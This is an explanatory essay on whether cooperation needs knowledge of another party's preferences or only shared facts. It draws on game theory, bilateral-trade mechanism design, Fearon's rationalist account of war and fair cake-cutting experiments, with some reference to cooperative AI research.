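# Is knowing another party's preferences necessary for cooperation, or are shared facts enough?

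## What would it mean for shared facts to be enough?

Parties who know little about each other often cooperate. For example, two drivers who have never met may arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Both can see the bridge and the other car, and both know they will block each other if neither gives way. Neither knows what the other wants. One may be late for a hospital appointment, while the other may be out for a drive and in no hurry. They usually get across anyway because one waits while the other goes, and both do better than if they had met in the middle.

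Trade between strangers is similar. The buyer and seller of a second-hand bicycle can agree on its age, its worn brakes and the shop price of a new one without knowing how much the other would really pay or accept. Pairs like these have a shared factual grounding: they agree on which actions are open to them and what those actions lead to. They don't know each other's preferences, meaning how the other ranks the possible outcomes. Game theorists, philosophers and AI researchers have each used their own methods to study how much such pairs can achieve with shared facts alone, and when they have to learn something about each other's wants.

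### What counts as cooperation

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperation by its result: the parties act in a way that benefits all of them when a worse combination of actions was also possible. The definition doesn't require any particular motive, so the drivers on the bridge cooperate even if neither cares about the other. It also doesn't specify how much either driver must know.

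Other definitions are more demanding. C Tilli (2024), in *Cooperative AI*, reports that researchers in the field have not agreed on a single definition, and favours defining "cooperative intelligence" as the ability to reach one's own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, with many partners and in many settings. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) proposes testing AI agents on their ability to achieve mutual gain, again with a wide range of partners. This breadth matters because an agent that has to do well with strangers cannot study each of them beforehand.

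A payoff table puts such situations into numbers. Each cell stands for one combination of choices. The numbers in it, the payoffs, show how much each player values the outcome, with the row player's number first. The best-known table is the Prisoner's Dilemma, to which Dafoe and colleagues give these values:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
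| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A strategy is a rule for how a player acts in every situation that could arise in the game. In a game with one simultaneous choice, the rule can be just "cooperate" or "defect"; over many rounds, it could be "cooperate first, then copy whatever the other player did last". An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If Column cooperates, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row loses 0.5 by cooperating and gets 0 by defecting. Row does better by defecting either way, and since the table is symmetrical, so does Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each player 0, although mutual cooperation would give each 1.

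An outcome is efficient, or Pareto efficient, if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Every cell except mutual defection is efficient. An efficient outcome can be very unfair, as in the two cells where a lone defector gets 1.5 and the other player gets −0.5.

Both players in this game can read the whole table, so they know what their actions lead to and exactly what the other prefers, and they still defect. As Dafoe and colleagues point out, more understanding would not help them; one player would need a way to commit to cooperating if and only if the other does. C Tilli concludes that two AI systems that each serve their own group faithfully can still produce a poor result for both groups. Knowing preferences therefore does not guarantee cooperation. Whether cooperation requires that knowledge is a separate question that arises only when the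 players cannot read the whole table.

### Private information and types

The drivers on the bridge are in that position. Each has private information, something relevant that one party knows and the other does not. The standard way of modelling it comes from the economist John Harsanyi. His *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) distinguished three things that players may not know: the physical outcome of their combined choices, how much a player values each outcome, and which strategies a player has available.

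He then reduced all three to one. A player's payoff depends on the outcome that the players' strategies produce and on the value the player sets on that outcome. In symbols, *U*(*s*) = *X*(*Y*(*s*)), where *s* is the combination of strategies, *Y* gives the outcome and *X* gives its value to the player. Missing information about either *Y* or *X* is therefore missing information about the payoff *U*. A strategy that a player does not have can be treated as one with a payoff so bad that the player would never use it.

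When players don't know each other's payoffs, their reasoning can regress endlessly. What one driver does depends on what she thinks the other wants, but also on what she thinks he thinks she wants, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this regress by giving each player a type, a label for everything the player privately knows, usually its own preferences. In his model, chance first draws a type for each player. Each player learns only its own type, but all of them know the probabilities of the draw. In his example, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial resources. Each can still work out which price will serve it best on average, because it knows how likely each kind of rival is.

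In its basic form, the model assumes that the players agree on those probabilities, which means they already share a good deal. A seller who knows that most buyers of old bicycles will pay between 60 and 100 pounds knows a lot about what such buyers want in general, even if he has no idea what the person in front of him wants. The price range is a fact, but it is also knowledge of preferences, though only in the aggregate.

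Putting everything into payoffs also hides the difference between facts and preferences. The two firms don't know a fact, their rival's costs, while the drivers don't know a preference, but the mathematics treats both cases alike. *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2023) distinguishes them by defining information as incomplete when the players lack common knowledge either of the rules of the game, such as what actions lead to, or of each other's preferences over the outcomes.

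The same line separates a preference from a passing opinion about which option is best. A passenger who says "take the coast road" may say so only because she believes it is quicker. If she learns that roadworks have closed a lane, she will name another road, although she still prefers arriving early to arriving late. Her opinion combined a belief about which road is quicker with a preference for arriving early, and only the belief changed. Two people who disagree about what to do may therefore have no conflict of preferences and may only need to compare facts. Someone's opinion is also a poor guide to their preferences unless one knows what they believed at the time.

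Knowledge of preferences also comes in degrees. Harsanyi notes that when outcomes are sums of money, players can usually assume that everyone prefers more to less. They may still not know how much risk another player would take to get more.

### The world, behaviour, preferences and beliefs

Dafoe and colleagues divide what an agent can understand about a joint situation into the world and the other party's behaviour, preferences, and beliefs, including its beliefs about the agent.

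Understanding the world means being able to predict what one's actions will lead to. Only the other party may know some of the relevant facts. For example, an investor and an entrepreneur may each be too unsure of a new business to put money into it, and may have to share what they privately know to find out whether it would be profitable for both. They don't need to learn each other's preferences to do this, but they do need some trust, since a party whose interests conflict with its partner's has a reason to misrepresent what it knows.

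Behaviour here means what the other party will do, especially in response to one's own actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), David Hume held that people must know what conduct to expect from one another for any coordinated activity. A driver who follows the British convention of keeping left relies on others to keep left too, but does not need to know where they are going.

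Knowing another party's preferences often helps predict what they will do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a couple lose each other in a department store and each heads for the coffee bar, because both know that they both love cappuccino. If they had agreed beforehand to meet at the main door, they would have found each other without thinking about coffee. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher David Lewis treated such an agreement as a coordination device, which gives two people a basis for expecting where to meet. Some pairs have no such device, and Dafoe and colleagues construct a game in which one player's doubt about what the other wants can keep both of them from getting the outcome they like best.

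The other party's beliefs matter because they also shape what it does. For example, a driver needs to judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed the car. Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but who may think that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. It is hard for a person to hold infinitely many levels of belief, but Dafoe and colleagues suggest that two or three may be enough in practice.

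Common ground, a related idea from the study of language, is the background that speakers take each other to share and rely on to be understood. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and sends Barney the same message separately. Both men have the information, but it is not common ground between them. It would be if she had written one email to both. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, hold that people cannot even begin to coordinate on what they are doing together, as two pianists must to play the same Mozart duet, without a vast amount of common ground.

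Shared facts may need to be common ground, not just facts that each party knows. Two drivers may each know that a bridge has a single lane but suspect that the other hasn't noticed. They then have a reason to fear a collision that they wouldn't have if the single lane were common ground. Common ground can also be false. Two drivers can treat it as common ground that a bridge is safe when it is about to collapse.

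### Is it enough to know the other party's strategy?

Dafoe and colleagues claim that agents need only a sufficient understanding of each other's strategies to find and sustain whatever cooperative equilibria exist. An equilibrium is a stable combination of strategies, and a player who knows the other's strategy can work out its own best reply without knowing why the other plays that way.

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) show that if each player is rational and knows its own payoffs and what the others will choose, their choices form an equilibrium. This follows directly, because a rational player who knows the others' choices picks a best reply to them, and an equilibrium is a set of choices that are best replies to one another. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs, or even that the others are rational.

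The result guarantees an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. For example, two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma who correctly foresee each other's defection meet every condition. The result also assumes that players know each other's choices, which people seldom do. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore also considered players who have only conjectures, or probabilities about what the other will do. With two players, the conjectures form an equilibrium if both players know both sets of payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures.

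So knowing preferences matters again as soon as the players are unsure of each other's moves. Suppose Colin thinks Rowena might make a certain move. He can infer little from her rationality unless he also knows what she wants and what she expects him to do. Once he knows all this, he can conclude that the move is a best reply to her expectations. The paper's examples show that equilibrium is no longer guaranteed if any of the conditions is dropped. Players who know almost nothing can still reach an equilibrium by luck, however, and in that sense no knowledge is strictly necessary.

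Dafoe and colleagues still have a practical reason for studying preferences, since nobody can observe a strategy directly. A strategy covers every situation that might arise, and an observer sees only the moves a party makes in the situations that do. Most games have far too many possible strategies for anyone to search through, and a party may have an incentive to misrepresent its own. Preferences, private information and beliefs cause behaviour, so an observer can use them to predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen. This matters most when two parties are trying to reach a new arrangement rather than maintain an old one, because they have no experience of the new one.

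The argument is incomplete, because nobody can observe preferences directly either. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to state their preferences fully, may lack conscious access to them, and may misreport them when interests conflict. If preferences are still the better thing to learn, it is probably because one preference can predict behaviour in many situations. Someone who knows that a driver is rushing to hospital can guess what he will do at the bridge, at the next traffic light and in the car park, whereas a record of how he behaves on bridges covers only bridges. That advantage shrinks when the same few situations recur, and watching what the other party does may then work just as well.

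### Enough for some gain, or for the best gain

Suppose two strangers, Ann and Ben, win a crate of four apples and four oranges, and get nothing unless they agree on how to divide it. They can count the fruit, but neither knows the other's tastes. An even split, with two apples and two oranges each, is easy to agree on. Suppose also that Ann values an apple at 3 and an orange at 1, and Ben values an apple at 1 and an orange at 3. The even split gives each of them 8. If Ann took all the apples and Ben all the oranges, each would get 12.

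The shared facts were enough for some mutual gain, 8 instead of 0, assuming only that both parties prefer having fruit to having none. They were not enough for the best gain available, because the even split is inefficient. In general, efficiency depends on both parties' rankings, so a party who knows only the facts and its own ranking cannot tell whether a different agreement would be better for both. Ann may be certain that Ben will accept an even split without knowing that he would rather have the oranges. Knowing his whole strategy would help her more, since it includes his answer to every division she might propose, but a whole strategy is very hard to learn.

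Some researchers measure how far an outcome falls short of the best gain. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) defines altruistic regret as the total, over all rounds, of how much less the AI system's partner receives than it would in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for the partner. The system's task is to keep this total low on average across partners of many types. An agent that settles for some gain with every partner could still score badly.

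Two parties can also cooperate without knowing each other's preferences if a third party collects them. Ann and Ben might each tell a friend in private what they like and let the friend divide the apples and oranges. The fruit would then go to the right people, although neither had told the other anything. Dafoe and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an individual who tries to do well with others and a planner who tries to improve the result for a whole group, and they hold that a competent planner should understand the individuals' interests. They suggest that AI systems could act as trustworthy mediators, and that cryptography can let someone use information for one narrow purpose while its owner otherwise keeps it private, as in medical research on many people's health records. Some person or system still has to take in the parties' preferences, however, and the parties may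 not report them honestly. Ann could claim to love oranges too, to get a larger share. The friend therefore needs a procedure under which a truthful answer serves Ann at least as well as a false one, which economists call incentive compatibility.

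## When does ignorance of the other party's preferences block cooperation?

Two partners can fail at a joint project because they don't know what each other wants, even when their interests don't conflict. Dafoe and colleagues show this with two researchers who each choose between two problems, C and D. The row researcher's payoff is again listed first.

| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
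|---|---|---|
| **Row works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Row is happy to work on either problem, C or D, as long as Column works on the same one. Column prefers C whatever Row does, since C gives Column 1 if Row picks C and 0.5 if Row picks D, while D always gives Column 0. Both do best when both choose C. If Row could see Column's payoffs, Row would expect Column to choose C and would choose it too. Dafoe and colleagues call this a one-sided assurance game.

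Now suppose that Row knows only its own payoffs and thinks Column will choose C with probability *p*. Row then expects *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) from working on C and 1 − *p* from working on D, so C is better only if *p* is above 1.1/2.1, or about 52%. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to choose C or D, it expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so it picks D. Column picks C, as it would have done anyway, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, instead of 1 each.

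Row needed to predict Column's choice. Knowing how Column ranked its preferences would have been enough, even without the numbers, but so would a track record. If Column had chosen C in nine of its last ten projects, Row could have put *p* near 90% without knowing why Column likes C.

Column could also just say, "I'm going to work on C." Row has good reason to believe this if Column wants company, because a Column who preferred D would say D. Row would have much less reason to believe it if Row suspected that Column wanted D to itself and was trying to send Row elsewhere. So even trusting a promise requires a rough idea of what the partner might want, though a much vaguer one than the table gives.

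### One buyer and one seller

In a sale, that kind of suspicion is usually reasonable. The seller of a second-hand bicycle has a reason to exaggerate how much he would miss it, and the buyer has a reason to play down how much she wants it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any mechanism could get round this. A mechanism is a fixed procedure that turns the parties' messages or moves into an outcome, such as sealed offers or a broker who questions each side in private. They wanted one that transfers the object whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise. They proved that no such mechanism exists under these conditions:

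- There is one buyer, one seller and one indivisible object.
- Each party knows its own value for the object but only the probabilities of the other's value, and the two values are independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both parties are neutral towards risk, and an extra pound is worth the same to them whether or not they have the object.
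- Either party can stay out if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the sale puts money in.

The theorem applies even if the buyer and seller agree on every fact about the bicycle, because neither knows how much it is worth to the other.

Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle to prove this for every way of haggling. In any bargaining game where both parties play equilibrium strategies, a broker could instead ask each of them privately for their value and then play their strategies for them. If either party could gain by lying to the broker, that party could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the original strategies weren't in equilibrium. It is therefore enough to check mechanisms in which both parties report their values and neither can gain by lying if the other is honest.

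The remaining step is to calculate how much a buyer must gain for her to report her value honestly. Suppose both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for £100. A buyer who values the bicycle at £61 can claim to value it at £60. She would then get it as often and on the same terms as a £60 buyer, but gain £1 more each time. So the mechanism must leave her at least what the £60 buyer expects to gain, plus £1 times that buyer's chance of a sale. In an efficient mechanism, a buyer with value *b* gets the bicycle with probability *b*, the chance that the seller's value is lower. Adding up these increments from 0 to *b* gives *b*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.

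By the same reasoning, sellers need 1/6 on average to stay honest, so keeping both sides honest costs 1/3. The sales produce an average gain of only 1/6, because the buyer has the higher value half the time and the average difference is then 1/3. The shortfall is 1/6, or £16.67 per pair. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate the same figure for the smallest subsidy that would make full efficiency possible.

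### How much the pair loses

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a simple form of haggling in which a buyer and a seller each write down a price without knowing the other's value for the object. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the object sells at the average of the two prices. Otherwise the seller keeps it. For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. They trade only if *b* is at least 1/4 more than *s*, so some sales that would benefit both of them fall through.

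Suppose the seller values his bicycle at £30 and the buyer would pay up to £50. Any price in between would suit both, but he asks for £45, she offers £41.67, and they part without a deal. She could have saved this deal by offering her full £50. But she doesn't know his value, and across all possible sellers, offering £50 would gain her £2.34 on average, while offering £41.67 gains her £3.13.

A sale would be worthwhile for half of all such pairs, but under this rule only 9/32 of all pairs, or 28%, make one. The lost sales are those with the least to gain, so the share of value lost is smaller than the share of sales lost. The average gain per pair is 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 they would get if every worthwhile sale went ahead. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other bargaining game the parties would willingly join has an equilibrium with a higher average gain.

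This loss results from the combination of ignorance and a motive to misreport. If the buyer and seller knew each other's values, one of them could name a price just inside the other's limit, and the other would have no reason to refuse it. If they were both honest, they could exchange values and split the difference. But a party whose value is private can misreport it to get a better price, at the risk of losing the sale.

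Sometimes the parties lose nothing by not knowing each other's values. In another of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal odds in each case. The rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" then produces every worthwhile sale, because a sale is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3. A seller who pretended that his value was 4 would only lose the sale. If every value in between were even slightly possible, full efficiency would again be impossible, although the rule would miss only rare sales involving those values.

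A fixed price also works if the seller's range of possible values lies entirely below the buyer's. If both parties know that the seller's value is below £60 and the buyer's is above £70, a price of £65 suits them both, and neither needs to know the other's exact value.

### Ways round the theorem

When a market has many buyers and sellers, each trader has less to gain by bluffing, so less is lost to it, and nobody has to learn what any particular trader wants. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) quantifies this for a market with *m* buyers and *m* sellers. Traders still misstate their values to move the price, but by an amount of order 1/*m*, and the resulting inefficiency is of order 1/*m*². Roughly, doubling the number of traders on each side halves the upper limit on misstatement and cuts the upper limit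 on the loss to a quarter. When many others are bidding, one offer rarely sets the price, so a trader who shades it risks losing the sale for little in return. An earlier paper, *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989), studied how fast the loss falls under one particular pricing rule.

Large markets don't help a couple dividing a house, because they can deal only with each other. But owning the house together may help them. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that joint owners can divide an object efficiently if their initial shares are equal enough. Suppose two partners each own half of a shop, and their values for the whole shop are again equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Each writes down a bid. The higher bidder takes the shop and pays the other partner half of the winning bid.

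In equilibrium each partner bids two-thirds of their value, so the partner who values the shop more always wins. Both are also willing to take part. Even a partner with a value of 1/2, who has the least to gain, expects about 0.29 from the procedure, compared with 0.25 from keeping half the shop. A sole owner who valued the shop highly would refuse these terms, which is why the shares have to be fairly equal.

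Jackson and Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that two parties can also get close to full efficiency by settling many similar questions together, and that the outcome approaches full efficiency as the number of questions grows. Suppose the buyer and seller are negotiating over a hundred bicycles, and the buyer's values for them vary independently. A broker who knows how such values usually vary can limit how many bicycles the buyer may describe as worth little to her. The buyer can then understate her value for one bicycle only by overstating it for another, so she risks missing the bicycles she wants most and getting ones she doesn't. The broker needs the same aggregate knowledge of preferences that Harsanyi's model assumes, but doesn't need to know beforehand how much the buyer values any particular bicycle.

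A quota based on the usual pattern of a party's values fits badly when there are only a few decisions, because her true values may not match that pattern. Adding even a second object complicates the analysis. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) consider two parties and two assets, and need three numbers instead of one to describe what each party privately knows.

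The theorem's assumption about money is also questionable. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that a single buyer and seller can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if gaining or losing money sufficiently changes how much they value the object. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. The paper also cites a 1991 result that a third party who knows neither value can make efficient trade possible by covering a shortfall, provided the expected gains are large.

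*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, the two lose at most half of the gains they could have made with full information. So if "enough" means some mutual gain, a buyer and seller can often manage without knowing each other's preferences, though they usually lose part of the best gain available.

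### Hidden resolve and hidden strength

When states fail to reach a deal, the result can be war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders would fight when both sides would lose less by agreeing beforehand to the terms a war would produce. In his example, two states can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 on average to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

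Hidden military strength can stop two states from agreeing on how to split $100. If each state is sure it would win a war, each values war at $80, and no split can give both that much. The odds of winning are a matter of fact. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree on the odds, so when leaders disagree, it must be because each side has military secrets.

The other obstacle is hidden resolve. A state's resolve is how much it is willing to suffer to get its way, which is a matter of preference. Fearon's model measures the cost of war relative to the value a state places on what is at stake, so a state that cares little about the dispute has a high cost of war in the model. Two states can agree exactly on the odds of victory and still go to war because one has misjudged the other's resolve.

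Suppose the odds are even, war costs state A $20, and A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. War costs state B either $10 or $40. If B's cost is $10, war is worth $40 to B, so B will let A take up to $60. If B's cost is $40, war is worth only $10 to B, so B will let A take up to $90. If A knew B's cost, it would demand the most B would accept, and there would be no war.

If A doesn't know B's cost of war, it must choose between demanding a safe $60 and a risky $90. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is $40. Demanding $90 then gives A an average of 0.6 × $90 + 0.4 × $30 = $66. That is more than $60, so A makes the larger demand and accepts a 40% chance of war. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, because a more generous offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the state making it.

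A can't find out what war would cost B by asking, because B would claim the lower cost whether or not it was true, in order to face a smaller demand. Fearon proves that when B loses nothing by making an announcement, the announcement changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, unless A picks its demands at random. B can make its claim believable by doing something a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but such steps can themselves make war more likely.

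Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, meanwhile, concealed how firmly Germany supported Austria, partly so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may have been slow to see that he needed to give a stronger warning. Fearon notes that some historians think Germany wanted the war. If they are right, misjudged resolve explains less of it.

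In his other case, the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, the hidden information was about military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about recent improvements in its own army. Sharing this knowledge might have persuaded Russia to make concessions. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's troops, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win. The two countries therefore couldn't establish shared facts about their relative strength, which mattered most, just by talking.

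Fearon treats the problem of trusting another state to keep an agreement as a separate cause of war, which can arise even when neither side has private information. He also suggests, citing Myerson and Satterthwaite, that private information may do more harm when the range of acceptable settlements is narrow. This fits the bicycle sales, where the deals that fell through were the ones in which the buyer and seller had the least to gain.

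### When the hidden preference is altruism

The preferences in these examples are about what a party wants for itself, but a party may also not know how much the other cares about it. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, September 2026), a theoretical draft, models this in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Each player values an outcome at its own payoff plus α times the other's payoff, so α is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for a player who cares about both payoffs equally. Each player knows only its own α.

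In one of Hashidate's examples, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −2. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *q* should cooperate if its α is at least (2 − *q*)/(2 + *q*). This threshold falls from 1 when the player is certain the other will defect to 1/3 when it is certain the other will cooperate.

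Suppose everyone knows that each player's altruism, α, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/3 and 1. If the players all expect cooperation, even the least altruistic of them cooperates, and if they all expect defection, practically everyone defects, so either expectation comes true. The players know the payoffs and the spread of altruism, but these are the same in both cases, so they can't work out what to expect from knowing how altruistic people are in general.

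In this example, however, universal cooperation is more stable than universal defection, which lasts only while everyone considers cooperation impossible. Suppose players initially expect a 50% chance of cooperation. Those with an α of at least 0.6 will then cooperate, and they make up 60% of players. If players come to expect 60%, about 69% will cooperate, and the share keeps rising towards 100%.

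There are two such outcomes only if the fear of being exploited also outweighs the temptation to exploit. In the example, a player loses 2 by cooperating with a defector but gains only 1 by defecting on a cooperator. In another example from Hashidate, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The temptation is now larger than the fear, so a player needs more altruism to cooperate when expecting cooperation than when expecting defection. There is then only one symmetric equilibrium, in which about 57% of players cooperate.

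Hashidate concludes that cooperation depends less on how altruistic players are than on what they believe about each other. This goes a little too far, because a completely selfish player would defect whatever it believed, and the example excludes such players by starting α at 1/3. The experimental support is also indirect. In a study Hashidate cites, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini raised only the payoff for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6, and cooperation rose from 23% to 60%. Hashidate's model predicts a rise, but so would many other models. Hashidate leaves it to future experiments to test whether separate groups settle on high and low cooperation under the same payoffs.

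Talking may also help these players less than it helped the two researchers. In the first example, even a player who plans to defect is better off if the other cooperates, and so has a reason to promise cooperation too. A researcher who wanted company on problem D had no reason to say C.

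## How do fair procedures and prices work without that knowledge?

Two children can divide a cake fairly without knowing each other's tastes if one cuts and the other chooses. The cutter can be sure of getting half the cake's value by cutting it into two pieces she likes equally, because either piece is then worth half to her. The chooser can be sure of at least half too, since two pieces that make up the whole cake can't both be worth less than half to him. They both have to see the same cake and understand the rule, but neither has to know or guess what the other likes.

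This doesn't contradict the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for one buyer and one seller, because cut-and-choose doesn't guarantee that every part of the cake goes to the child who likes it more. It guarantees only that each child gets half by their own reckoning.

### What the cutter gains by knowing

Suppose the whole cake is worth 100 points to each child. The cutter likes every part of it equally, while the chooser likes only the icing, which covers the left half. If she cuts down the middle, he takes the left half and gets 100, and she gets 50. If she knows he likes only the icing, she can cut just over a quarter of the way from the left edge. The left piece then has slightly more than half of the icing, so he still takes it, but it is worth only about 50 to him. She keeps nearly three-quarters of the cake and gets about 75.

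Her knowledge gets her 25 more points and leaves him with 50 fewer, so their total falls from 150 to 125. Adding up the points assumes that a point means as much to one child as to the other. Without that assumption, neither division is better, because both are efficient.

When the children's tastes differ, the same kind of knowledge can help both of them. Suppose the cutter likes only the left half of the cake and the chooser likes only the right half. If she doesn't know his tastes, she cuts at the quarter mark, which divides the cake equally by her own tastes. She gets 50, and he gets 100 by taking the rest, including a quarter of the cake that only she wants. If she knew his tastes, she could cut down the middle and they would both get 100. But she could also cut just short of the three-quarter mark, which would still give her 100 but leave him with little more than 50, so the best result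 for the pair would depend on her goodwill.

Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, know of only one modern use of such a procedure, in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. An applicant for seabed mining rights must propose an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The international seabed authority then picks one part to reserve for its own mining or for joint work with developing countries. The applicant doesn't know which part it will keep, so it has a reason to make the two parts equally good.

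### Dividing a cake among three

When three people divide a cake, a fair share can mean two things. A division is proportional if each person thinks they got at least a third of the cake's value, and envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Someone who thinks they got 35% of the value and another person got 50% has a proportional share but still envies that person.

In a proportional procedure adapted from the mathematicians Dubins and Spanier, three people each mark the point where everything to the left is worth a third of the cake to them. Whoever makes the leftmost mark takes the piece up to it and leaves, and the other two repeat the process with the rest. Both think the piece taken was worth no more than a third, so in their view at least two-thirds remains for them to share. The person who left first may still envy one of them, because the two may divide the rest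 in a way that looks very uneven to that person.

The Selfridge–Conway procedure prevents envy, but takes more steps:

1. Alice cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally.
2. Bob trims the piece he likes best until it only ties with his second favourite, and puts the trimmings aside.
3. Carol takes whichever piece she likes best.
4. Bob chooses next, but must take the trimmed piece if Carol has left it. Alice gets the last piece.
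5. If Carol has the trimmed piece, Bob cuts the trimmings into three equal parts by his own reckoning. Carol picks a part first, then Alice, then Bob. If Bob has the trimmed piece, he and Carol swap roles.

Carol doesn't envy anyone in the main division because she chose first. Bob gets one of his two joint favourites, and Alice always gets an untrimmed piece. Alice can't envy the holder of the trimmed piece, however the trimmings are divided, because that piece and all its trimmings together were worth only a third of the whole to her. All three need to know only their own tastes to follow these steps. The guarantee fails if someone cuts or trims dishonestly, and Kyropoulou and colleagues prove that someone who does this may get a better share but end up envious.

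### When people learn each other's tastes

Kyropoulou and colleagues tested these procedures by having 133 people divide cakes on a computer screen. Their opponents were automated and always cut and chose honestly, according to tastes the experimenters had assigned them, but the participants didn't know this. Each cake was a line with the participant's favourite stretches in green. Those stretches were worth 120 points in total, which the experimenters exchanged for money. Participants always cut first. They divided each cake seven times with the same opponents, and saw the opponents' tastes only in the last two rounds. In a second experiment, 114 people divided cakes with one another, in random roles.

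The table gives the average scores before and after participants saw the others' tastes. "Both cut" is a version of cut-and-choose in which both people mark their halfway point. The cut falls midway between the marks, and each person takes the side with their own mark. In "last diminisher", one person marks off a piece, the others may shrink it in turn, and whoever marked or shrank it last takes it.

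| | Automated opponents, before | Automated opponents, after | Human opponents, before | Human opponents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut-and-choose** | 77 | 87 | 92 | 97 |
| **Both cut** | 84 | 88 | 71 | 68 |
| **Dubins–Spanier, three people** | 48 | 45 | 75 | 81 |
| **Last diminisher, three people** | 40 | 46 | 70 | 78 |
| **Selfridge–Conway** | 44 | 49 | 52 | 54 |

In the first experiment, an honest cut in cut-and-choose would have given participants 60 points. They averaged 87 once they knew the opponent's tastes, but they could have had all 120. Their favourite stretches ended at unit 430 of the cake's 600 units, and the opponent's halfway point was at 480, so a cut anywhere between those points would have left them with everything they wanted.

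In the Dubins–Spanier procedure the average fell slightly, from 48 to 45, possibly by chance. An honest mark was worth 40 points, while a mark just to the left of the nearest opponent's would have been worth 80. Participants who marked to the right of that opponent lost everything up to the opponent's mark and could get at most 40 points from the rest of the cake. Kyropoulou and colleagues think participants often reused a trick that had worked before, such as cutting a little further to the right, in procedures where it hurt them.

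Knowing the opponent's tastes accounts for only part of the rise from 77 to 87. The cutters' average had already risen from 68 in the first round to 82 in the fifth, before they saw those tastes, and it reached 89 in the seventh. They may have worked out some of the tastes from the opponent's earlier choices or got better at the game, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. Many cutters also made mistakes in reasoning. Some saw the opponent take the right-hand piece and then cut further left in a later round, which could only leave them with a smaller piece. Only 24% of cutters never made a mistake of this kind.

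Participants became less honest as the rounds went on, but also less envious. In cut-and-choose against automated opponents, they envied the opponent in 8% of rounds before seeing its tastes and in 4% afterwards. Envy also fell in Selfridge–Conway, from 30% to 24%, but rose from 62% to 71% in the three-person Dubins–Spanier procedure. Kyropoulou and colleagues attribute most of the envy in cut-and-choose to experimental cuts that went wrong, and people who know the other's tastes have less need to experiment. But envy is a crude measure of fairness. In the icing example, the chooser gets half of what he would have had if the cutter hadn't known his tastes, yet he doesn't envy her, because he prefers his icing to her larger piece.

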